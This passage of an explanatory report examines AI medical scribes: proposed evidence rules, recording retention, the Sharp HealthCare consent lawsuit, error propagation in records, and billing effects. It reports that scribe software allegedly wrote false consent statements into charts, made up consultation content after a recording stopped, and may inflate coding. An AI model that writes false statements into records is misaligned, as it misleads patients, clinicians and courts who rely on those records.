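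Overall, courts will probably admit most signed AI-drafted notes. The more important disputes are likely to be about how much weight individual sentences deserve.

### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

A federal committee has considered a separate rule for evidence produced by AI, proposed Rule 707, which was published for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the reliability standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, but only if the output would count as expert testimony had it come from a human witness.

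The committee decided in May 2026 not to move the proposal forward. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that members revised the text and wanted technology experts to examine it in the fall. The revised version, which would need another round of public comment, refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect.

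Even if the rule were in force, it probably wouldn't cover most signed notes. The clinic would offer the note as the doctor's account, and much of it isn't expert opinion, such as how long the patient had coughed. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's example was an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

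The case for applying the rule is stronger when the software inferred a diagnosis that the doctor never stated. If "Asthma" came from the model, the signature could let AI output into evidence without the reliability check. The committee wanted to prevent something similar when a technician who merely pressed a button presents the output. But a doctor is qualified to diagnose asthma and can answer questions about it in court. That makes the signature a better safeguard than the technician's testimony, though an unsigned draft would lack it.

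The revised proposal is still useful to lawyers. Under its explanatory note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have tested the system. Lawyers can already raise these points when challenging a clinical note's trustworthiness.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on evidence that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part". Taken literally, that wording could cover an invented line in a note, but the committee wrote it for deepfakes, which are passed off as something they are not. The note about the cough is the clinic's authentic signed note, even though parts of it are false.

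### What remains after a visit

A visit with a scribe can leave up to five kinds of trace.

| Trace | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The words, tone and pauses | Misses gestures and anything said while the recorder was off |
| Transcript | The words as the software recognized them | Can contain misheard words and wrong speakers |
| Draft note | What the software wrote before the clinician changed it | Can contain omissions and fabrications |
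| Audit trail | Who opened, changed and signed the note, and when | Can't show how carefully anyone read it |
| Signed note | What the clinician accepted as the account of the visit | Doesn't show which words the clinician chose |

Hospitals keep signed notes for years, but retention of drafts, recordings and transcripts varies. The audit trails that Cho and colleagues used at UC Irvine preserved the drafts, while the vendor in the Hawaii pilot deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. *Always On*, from ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, says that audio retention depends on how each system is designed and configured, and advises practices to ask their vendor.

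In the Los Angeles Times article *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026), mental health clinicians at Kaiser Permanente say they asked how long recordings last, where they are stored and who has access, but didn't get answers. One of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, sits on a union bargaining committee and so has a dispute with the employer, but that doesn't make the questions less reasonable.

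Patients may find even less. Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (San Diego Union-Tribune) that Abridge's website refers them to their own provider's privacy notice. Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that uses Abridge, had a privacy policy on its website dated April 14, 2003. The important terms are presumably in the contract between the vendor and the health system.

Health systems also have to decide which material belongs to the official, or "legal", medical record. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* lists drafts, transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternate recommendations. A confidence score could reveal that the software was unsure whether the patient had said "do" or "don't".

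A recording left out of the medical record may still be obtained in a lawsuit. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, a party can request documents and data that were never part of the patient's chart. ProAssurance has no doubt that a complete recording would be discoverable if the system had kept it.

Getting the recording without a lawsuit is harder. Gail Renee Raphael sought the recording of a telehealth visit with a physician at The Vancouver Clinic under a law that gives patients access to their healthcare information. She argued that the recording fell outside the law's exception for information compiled and used solely for purposes such as quality assurance or administration, but she lost, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

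Providers have up to fifteen working days, or about three weeks, to answer such requests. That is most of a 30-day retention period, so even a patient with a right to the recording would have to ask for it quickly.

### Whether to keep the recordings

A recording contains much more than the note, including remarks about relatives, small talk and things the patient would not want in writing. If it leaks, nobody can make it private again. This argument for deleting recordings is especially strong in mental health care, where patients may say less if they think a recording will be kept for years.

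Several lawsuits concern what vendors do with recordings. The National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI* describes a suit filed in November 2026. In it, a mother alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio recorded her children's visits without meaningful notice or consent, and that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used visit data to improve its products. According to *AI in the Exam Room*, also in The National Law Review, a suit against Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania alleges that patients knew about the AI tool but not that Abridge would receive their conversations and could keep them for commercial purposes.

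A ruling about another kind of software shows why retaining conversations can increase a vendor's legal risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California let wiretapping claims proceed against Otter.ai, whose assistant joins online meetings and transcribes them, as The National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* explains. Otter argued that it was only the meeting host's recording tool, but the court treated it as an outside eavesdropper because it allegedly kept the conversations and used them to train its own models. This was an early ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations, before any trial.

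The court's reasoning depends on the company using the recordings for its own purposes. A hospital could forbid that in its contract and still keep the audio to check notes. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), advice from a law firm that represents employers, recommends contracts that give the customer control of retention and deletion, prohibit other uses without explicit consent, and require a log of every access. These terms would address some privacy objections, but not those of patients who want no recording at all.

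Storing the recordings costs little. Speech compressed to 32 kilobits a second takes up about 3.6 megabytes for a 15-minute visit, or 14 gigabytes a year for a doctor with 4,000 visits. Securing the files, finding the right one and having lawyers review it probably cost more.

Hospitals may also want to delete the audio because it could be used against them or their doctors. ProAssurance warns that even a seemingly minor inconsistency between the audio and the note could be damaging in court. Such inconsistencies would be easy to find, because a strict reviewer can find something to correct in almost any draft and some of those differences would remain after signing. A lawyer could use a trivial one to make a careful doctor look careless. But routine deletion also destroys evidence that could clear a doctor who gave a warning the patient has forgotten.

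In general, US law requires an organization to stop deleting relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. If recordings are deleted after 30 days, they will often be gone before anyone expects one. Thirty days gives patients who read their notes promptly some time to object, but malpractice claims often arise months later. Keeping a random sample of recordings, with the patients' consent, would let a hospital measure how many errors remain in signed notes. The sample would rarely help in an individual dispute, because it would probably not include the disputed visit.

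### A dispute over "risks discussed"

Suppose a doctor prescribes ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that in rare cases causes a tendon to tear. Two months later, the patient's Achilles tendon ruptures. She says the doctor never mentioned tendons, but the signed note contains "risks discussed".

With the audio, a court can hear what the doctor said. "This one can occasionally damage tendons, so stop if your heel hurts" would support the doctor. "Any antibiotic can upset your stomach" would make the note literally true but would support the patient, because the doctor had discussed a different risk. If the recording doesn't mention risks, the line in the note looks like a fabrication.

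Even then, the doctor might have given the warning by phone the next day, or handed over a leaflet without comment. The recording also can't show whether a warning was clear enough, although a follow-up question from the patient would suggest she understood it. A transcript without the audio is less reliable evidence on most of the same questions. If the word "tendon" appears in it, someone probably said it, but the software may have attributed it to the wrong speaker.

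With only the draft and the audit trail, the court can find out where the words in the note came from. The table gives four possibilities.

| Draft | Signed note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of risks | "Risks discussed" | The doctor added the words |
| "Risks discussed" | "Risks discussed" | The software wrote the words and the doctor accepted them |
| "Discussed risk of tendon injury" | "Risks discussed" | The doctor shortened a more specific statement |
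| "Discussed risk of nausea" | "Risks discussed" | The doctor made a narrow statement more general |

Words the doctor added are stronger evidence than words the software produced, because the doctor was at the visit. But the doctor may have added them out of habit or to support a bill, as some clinicians do with the options they discussed. The time of the edit can help distinguish these explanations. A doctor who typed "risks discussed" two minutes after the visit was probably relying on memory, while one who added it after hearing about the ruptured tendon had an obvious motive.

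If the software wrote the words, the audit trail might show how long the note was open. Five seconds is too short to read a long note, but three minutes doesn't prove that the doctor read this line. The more specific drafts are better evidence of what was said, because software is unlikely to invent "tendon injury" in a visit where nobody mentioned tendons. It still could, since a language model can associate the drug with its known risks.

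If the signed note is the only record, the court can tell that the doctor accepted the words "risks discussed" on a certain date, but not which risks they refer to or who chose them. The doctor may testify that they usually warn patients about the risk to tendons, and the patient may testify that she would have refused the drug if she had known about it. The judge or jury then has to decide whom to believe, and the note helps only a little.

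The same note would have been weak evidence ten years ago if "risks discussed" had come from a template. But the doctor could have testified that they chose the template and knew what it contained. A scribe may include the phrase in the note for one visit and omit it from the next, so the doctor can't explain its presence as part of a fixed routine.

### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

The case that most directly raises the problem of false statements in notes is about consent to being recorded. In April 2025, Abridge (2025) announced that Sharp HealthCare would introduce the company's scribe throughout the organization. On November 26, 2025, Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp in San Diego Superior Court, asking to represent a larger group of people with similar claims.

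Saucedo alleges that a Sharp clinic recorded his appointment in July 2025 without his knowledge or consent. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo learned of the recording when he read his medical notes. According to the complaint, Abridge automatically wrote in patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

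The complaint also alleges that when Saucedo contacted the clinic, it apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. According to Fisher Phillips, the complaint also alleges that the vendor could not delete the file immediately on request.

The suit estimates that the clinics may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. It seeks damages, a court order against using the tool without proper consent, and correction of the records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports, citing the complaint, that Saucedo wants his own record amended. Sisson reports that the suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation under state law. If a court awarded that amount once for each of 100,000 patients, the total would be $500 million.

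Sharp told Sisson that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation. Abridge did not respond to the newspaper. All claims about what happened at the clinic therefore come from one side. Abridge advises clinicians on its support pages to follow their organization's consent guidelines, and suggests wording that ends with "Is that okay with you?" These pages don't establish what anyone said to Saucedo.

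The case was still open in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, when patients brought similar claims against two other California systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The three plaintiffs in *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also allege that Abridge recorded their visits without their knowledge. No court has yet tested the allegations against either system.

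The recording Saucedo complains about would probably also be the best evidence of whether the clinic asked him for consent. If the vendor deleted it after about a month, it was gone roughly three months before he sued.

### Why a standard consent sentence is weak evidence

If software inserts "The patient consented to the recording" into every note, the sentence contains no information about the particular visit, even though it looks like the doctor's firsthand testimony.

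Suppose the doctors at a clinic ask for consent in 90% of visits, patients always agree, and the software adds the sentence to every note. A reader who finds the sentence in a note should still put the chance that the doctor asked at 90%, exactly as before reading it. Now suppose that the doctors type the sentence themselves, in 95% of the visits in which they asked and 10% of those in which they forgot. The chance that the doctor asked, given that the sentence is in the note, is then

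(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 0.99.

If the sentence is missing, the chance falls to about 33%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the sentence is useful as evidence only if doctors leave it out when they haven't asked.

The scribe usually has no basis for the sentence either. When clinicians ask for consent before recording, as they typically did at the English sites, the scribe never receives the question or the answer. A sentence about consent is then at best an assumption that the clinic followed its procedure. A doctor reviewing the draft may also have trouble noticing that the sentence is false, because it describes what the doctor normally does and was supposed to do.

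"Consented" in a note can be as vague as "risks discussed". The patients in the Allegheny case allegedly knew that the clinic would use an AI tool, so a note could truthfully record that they had agreed to it, but it would not show that they had agreed to let a company keep their conversations. Guidance for clinicians in UTHealth Houston's *Introducing* lists data handling, data storage and the right to decline among the things consent should cover.

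A false consent sentence could also weaken the rest of the note as evidence. The patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who signed one false statement about the visit may have signed others, or that the way the note was prepared makes all of it untrustworthy. The clinic could answer that an automatic sentence about the recording is little evidence of whether the doctor checked the diagnosis. That may be true, but the clinic would then have to argue that the doctor's signature means less for some sentences than for others.

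Fisher Phillips advises organizations to turn off automatic consent statements, require someone to confirm consent manually, and store the record of consent separately from the note. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it obtains written consent once a year and verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit. The written form is independent evidence that the patient knew about the scribe, but it doesn't prove that anyone asked again on a particular day. To document that day's consent, the clinician could start recording after the patient agrees and then have the patient confirm the agreement aloud. The recorded confirmation would last only until the vendor deleted the audio.

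## What a signed note does after the visit

Few signed notes reach a court, and most of their readers are other clinicians, billing staff, insurers and patients, who usually rely on the text without asking how it was written. An error left in the note at signing can therefore affect care and payment long after the visit. Accurate notes that are longer than they used to be can also have these effects.

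### A scan that showed no demyelination

Demyelination is damage to the coating around nerves, and it underlies multiple sclerosis. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient whose test result, from an MRI scan according to Digital Trends, was "null demyelination", meaning there was none. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Both articles rely on a Guardian report about the work of Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients.

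The original publication, Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), quotes a patient whose summary "gave a misdiagnosis". The patient, who works in healthcare, noticed the error and pointed it out. The provider eventually corrected it and called it a typo. This may well be the same case, but the patient doesn't name the disease in the quotation.

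Healthwatch England began the research after patients told its local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. It commissioned a nationally representative YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and separately invited people to describe their experiences. The misdiagnosis comes from the 44 stories it received. People with complaints are more likely to answer such an invitation, so the stories show what can go wrong but not how often. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes.

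### How the error could spread

It is also unclear how far the false diagnosis spread before it was corrected. The steps below could have followed if a clinician had signed the summary and nobody had noticed the error.

Suppose the patient sees a general practitioner six months later about tingling in one hand. The doctor reads that a scan showed demyelination, suspects multiple sclerosis and doesn't look for a trapped nerve. The new note begins "Known demyelination, now tingling in right hand". The diagnosis now appears in two signed notes, and a later reader could take the second as independent confirmation, although it repeats an error caused by a word missing from the first.

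The doctor's referral to a neurologist may repeat this history without including the scan report. If the neurologist works at another hospital and can't open the report, the letter may be the best evidence they have. Scribes can also draft referral and discharge letters, as Cresswell and colleagues point out, so one mistake in a transcript can enter both the note and the letter on the same day.

The problem list, the EHR's index of a patient's conditions, can also carry an error forward. An entry that reads only "demyelination" has no surrounding text that might make a reader suspicious, and it stays on the list until someone removes it. It could even affect treatment for another disease. Doctors generally avoid TNF inhibitors, a group of arthritis drugs, in people with demyelinating disease, so a rheumatologist might withhold one from a patient who could have taken it safely. Medication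 lists carry errors forward in a similar way. Sorin and Klang give the example of a wrong dose that is repeated in the next list.

Copying text from a signed note also copies its errors, and correcting the original normally leaves the copies unchanged. About half the words in the Pennsylvania records that Steinkamp and colleagues analyzed were duplicates.

Finally, an AI program may summarize the whole chart. It might find one scan report that rules out demyelination and five notes that mention it. If the program treated repetition as evidence, it would repeat the error. A better program would flag the contradiction, but it could do so only because the scan report is still in the chart. If the signed note for the patient with the cough leaves out her penicillin rash and nobody else has recorded it, the summary can't include it.

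### Harm that patients have reported

The patient who told Healthwatch England about the misdiagnosis called it "a very traumatising experience". The provider corrected the record, but the patient had still been harmed.

MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes an anonymous, unverified Reddit post by a physician assistant on medical leave with a serious illness. According to the post, notes from ambient software gave the wrong dates for the start of symptoms and recorded acute problems as chronic, preexisting ones, and other clinicians copied the errors into later notes. The writer reported that the record was now under scrutiny and that the errors were "creating so many hurdles" over disability leave. The account shows why a reviewer who rates errors only by their clinical risk can underestimate them, since a wrong onset date may make no difference to treatment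 but still decide whether an insurer pays.

A more detailed case from London involves Anima Health's Annie, a tool that summarizes documents instead of recording visits. According to *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?*, Annie summarized a hospital visit for tonsillitis as likely angina and type 2 diabetes. A staff member noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The patient, a healthy man in his twenties, then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, and a nurse questioned the entry at a blood test the next day. Fortune (2025) likewise reports that the practice seems not to have dealt with the errors before they entered the record.

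None of these three accounts includes a physical injury, but other cases that The Next Web lists could have led to one. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name, and one left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. It is unclear whether any of these patients took the wrong drug or went without the right one.

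An earlier review, Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), describes a reported case in which the recording stopped halfway through a consultation and the software made up the second half. Healthwatch England asks the NHS to collect and examine AI errors systematically and to encourage patients to report them. Until that happens, most known cases will be ones that a patient happened to notice.

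### Following notes after signing

Two short pieces in *JMIR Medical Informatics* argue that researchers should measure this later stage. In the editorial *AI Scribes: Are We Measuring What Matters?*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) accept that scribes save time and ask what happens to patients. They call scribes a "gateway technology" because what a scribe records determines the information available to later systems, including other AI tools. They also want scribes compared fairly with clinicians working without them, who make mistakes too when tired and overloaded.

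Sorin and Klang replied with a more specific proposal. They want researchers to follow information from the signed note into later notes, referrals, handoffs, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. At each point, researchers would check whether the information was complete and correct, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it had affected care. Their letter contains no data, and it leaves the design open. A workable version might look like this:

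1. Compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings and list the errors.
2. Search each patient's record for the same errors over the following year.
3. Note when someone corrected an error and whether the correction reached the copies.
4. Ask clinicians who don't know how the note was written to judge whether the error changed a diagnosis, test or prescription.
5. Repeat all this for visits without a scribe.

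Researchers would have to count sign-off failures separately from wrong notes. If a false diagnosis from one visit appears in nine later notes, ten notes are wrong, but sign-off failed only once. Reporting only the number of wrong notes would make the original review look much worse than it was.

A researcher who finds a false diagnosis in a live record also can't ethically leave it there to see where it spreads, so the study would probably have to examine visits from a year or more earlier, whose recordings may no longer exist.

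### How patients find and correct errors

Patients are well placed to notice errors about their own history if they see the notes. US federal rules require providers to give patients electronic access to most notes without unnecessary delay. In England, the AI-generated summary becomes part of the record that patients can view in the NHS App, according to a Healthwatch survey form.

A quarter of adults have found errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. The survey covered all records, however staff had produced them, and counted people rather than notes, so it doesn't provide an error rate for scribes. Patients often can't tell whether a scribe was used. In the YouGov poll for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used,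 either because none was or because nobody had told them.

Checking is also harder for some patients. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI notes in the app didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say. Such patients may be more likely to have errors in their notes and less able to get them corrected.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients the right to ask a provider to amend their records. The provider normally has 60 days to act on the request and can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include when it later discloses the disputed entry. In the United Kingdom, data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally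 within a month.

These rights work best when independent evidence exists. The patient with the false demyelination could point to the scan report, but the patient with the cough would have only her word. Opinions are even harder to challenge, because a diagnosis that later proves wrong can remain in the record as an accurate account of what the doctor thought at the time. But if the scribe turned "could be asthma" into "Asthma", the entry misstates the doctor's opinion, and the patient may have no way to show that.

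Even a successful request usually leads to an amendment rather than a deletion. This can frustrate patients, but if a doctor ordered tests because of the false diagnosis, deleting it would leave the tests unexplained. Allowing deletions would also let a clinic quietly rewrite a note after a complaint.

The amendment has to reach copies of the note too. A US provider that accepts a request to amend a record must make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. UK law imposes a similar duty to tell recipients, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is much easier for a referral letter sent to a known address than for a phrase that several colleagues have pasted into their own notes.

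### How a fuller note can raise the bill

US insurers pay for most clinic visits by level, from 1 to 5, based on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. A note that says only "Cough, start inhaler" may support only a lower level. A note that also records the X-ray result, the suspected asthma and the reason for the prescription can support a higher level for the same work. Scribes also often suggest codes that a physician might have left out, according to Advisory Board (2026).

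Diagnoses have a separate effect in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run plans for Medicare patients. The government pays a plan more if its members have more recorded illness (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). Doctors get a share only if their contract with the plan provides for it. The same insurer can therefore gain from a longer list of diagnoses in Medicare Advantage but lose from a more detailed note where it pays by the visit.

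Some vendors now sell scribes partly on this basis. Dai and colleagues quote a 2025 funding announcement in which Ambience claimed that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* examined online discussions in which several clinicians doubted that scribes let them see more patients, and many valued the software for completeness and for capturing the language that payment rules require.

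### What the billing studies found

The strongest billing study, from UCSF, is Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues' *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026). It compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, across about 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. Like the five-system study of time savings, it used a difference-in-differences design. Its main outcome was the relative value unit (RVU), a measure of the work in each service that payers use to set prices.

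| Outcome | Change among adopters, relative to non-adopters (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 (0.02 to 0.07) |
| Visits per week | +0.80 (0.05 to 1.56) |
| RVUs per week | +1.81 (0.86 to 2.75) |

The weekly RVU gain is worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates, compared with about $2,000 a year ($167 a month) in the five-system study. UCSF reports that weekly RVUs rose 5.8% and visits rose 2.8%. RVUs per visit therefore rose about 3% (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.03), so roughly half the gain came from more visits and half from more billing per visit.

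Here too, physicians chose whether to use a scribe. Holmgren and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the extra RVUs reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding, which means billing for more than the visit justifies. Insurers denied claims no more often than before, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an insurer can pay a claim without checking it against what happened during the visit.

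Two larger increases have had more publicity but are harder to attribute to scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* examined claims from six large health systems that had announced using scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new ones.

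Much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without AI. The analysis has no comparison group of systems without scribes, and for much of the period few doctors anywhere had an AI scribe. New coding rules in 2021 also put less weight on the recorded history and examination and more on decisions and time. In Trilliant Health's own earlier data, the share of established-patient visits coded as level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% across physician offices between 2018 and 2023.

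The insurers' case rests largely on *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US insurers. It covers hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where coded complexity grew fastest, the share of eligible admissions coded as complex rose from about 47% to almost 60%, compared with a rise of about 4 percentage points elsewhere, according to Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026). But the analysts selected those hospitals for their fast growth, so a large increase there was guaranteed.

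*BCBS study*, from Becker's, reports that at the fastest-growing hospitals, the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anemia from acute blood loss after childbirth rose from roughly 4% to more than 12%. Treatment didn't increase to match. Many of the patients never had a transfusion or other appropriate treatment, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*.

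BCBSA estimates that about $2.3 billion in national spending "may be tied" to aggressive AI-enabled coding. But Digital Health Insights points out that the analysis doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. Hospitals also have AI programs that read finished records and propose codes, and these could raise the number of anemia diagnoses even when no scribe is used.

### Better records or inflated bills

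On one reading, scribes record work that doctors were already doing but not writing down. Dai and colleagues note that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how complex a decision was. Allison Oakes of Trilliant Health told TechTarget that some may also have billed too little because they feared fraud laws. In the trial by Afshar and colleagues, professional coders judged the diagnosis codes more accurate when clinicians used a scribe, which gives this reading some support.

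Trilliant Health goes further and argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy across unrelated health systems. That doesn't follow, because if a popular product tends to describe problems as slightly more serious than they were, unrelated hospitals will all send higher bills without anyone coordinating or intending it.

Insurers think bills now exceed the care given. The anemia figures are the best evidence for this view, because they compare the code with the treatment. Their view can be right for some codes and the other view right for others. A scribe could correctly add a patient's long-standing diabetes to one note and exaggerate a passing mention of low mood in another.

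Clinicians may also change what they say during visits. A doctor who learns that the scribe will record anything said aloud might mention an old diagnosis just to get it into the note. The note would match the recording, so an audit comparing the two would find nothing wrong, but the patient would have received no extra care.

Some insurers have acted before better evidence is available. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews, according to Dai and colleagues. Cigna's policy gives doctors a reason to document even more. The UCSF data end in April 2025, before the policy began, so they can't be used to measure how much of the extra revenue would remain under it. Insurers can also audit more claims or cut their basic rates in the next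 contract, so clinics that never bought a scribe may get lower rates because of those that did.

Hospitals reply that insurers shouldn't complain because they upcode themselves, and the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a body of evidence that health plans do this. That may be true, but it doesn't make the hospitals' own codes any more accurate.

In private, the two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which convened insurers, providers and investors, told Advisory Board that they considered it "quite clear" that scribes increase coding intensity. She also acknowledged, according to Axios, that good data for 2025 are still lacking. Researchers at the University of Minnesota are comparing Medicare claims nationwide before and after clinicians' health systems adopted scribes, and plan to finish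 in December 2026 (McDill, 2026). Claims data can show whether bills rose, but someone would still have to compare signed notes with the visits to find out whether the higher bills were justified.

### Longer notes, similar wording and lost reasoning

An error-free note can still serve its readers less well than before. Length is the easiest change to measure. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' notes at the University of California, Irvine, from the three months before they received a scribe with those written afterwards. Among the 42 physicians with a month of data, the average note grew from 7,952 to 8,482 characters (6.7%). The combined length of all notes for an appointment grew by 13%.

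The study had no control group, and the 42 physicians may not be typical of the 124 who enrolled. The increase in the length of a single note was about the same size in the smaller groups with two or three months of data, but it was no longer statistically significant.

An extra 530 characters is about 90 words, which take a little over 20 seconds to read. The physicians saved about 67 seconds writing each note, so if three colleagues read the whole note, their combined extra reading time would be about as long as the time its author saved. In practice they would probably skim, which is faster but makes it easier to miss important information.

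Uniform wording is harder to assess. Cho and colleagues measured how clinicians at the same university changed the vocabulary of their drafts, but not whether different clinicians' signed notes had become more alike. Researchers could test this by comparing how similar different doctors' notes were before and after they got a scribe. Some similarity is useful, since a standard layout helps a reader find the allergies. But if the adjectives come from the software, a colleague who knows that a particular doctor writes "unwell" only when seriously worried loses that signal.

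The loss of the clinician's own reasoning matters more, but the evidence for it is still mostly clinicians' own accounts. Some doctors in the English pilot found that AI summaries didn't help them recall a visit. According to the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, some clinicians have also reported not recognizing their own notes or not remembering the patient the next time. These reports don't show how often this happens or whether care suffers.

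Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a study that comes closer to measuring an effect on decisions. It evaluated a Korean system that drafts clinical documents, and experts judged that about one in six of its pre-anesthesia assessments would negatively affect clinical decisions. The experts were reviewing drafts and did not observe what doctors did with them.

Patients may change what they say, too. In the poll for Healthwatch England, 48% of adults said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but 28% would be when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. One patient who found out afterwards that a scribe had been running said they would not have told the doctor some things if they had known. Patients who do know may leave such things out, and comparing the note with the recording would not reveal what is missing.
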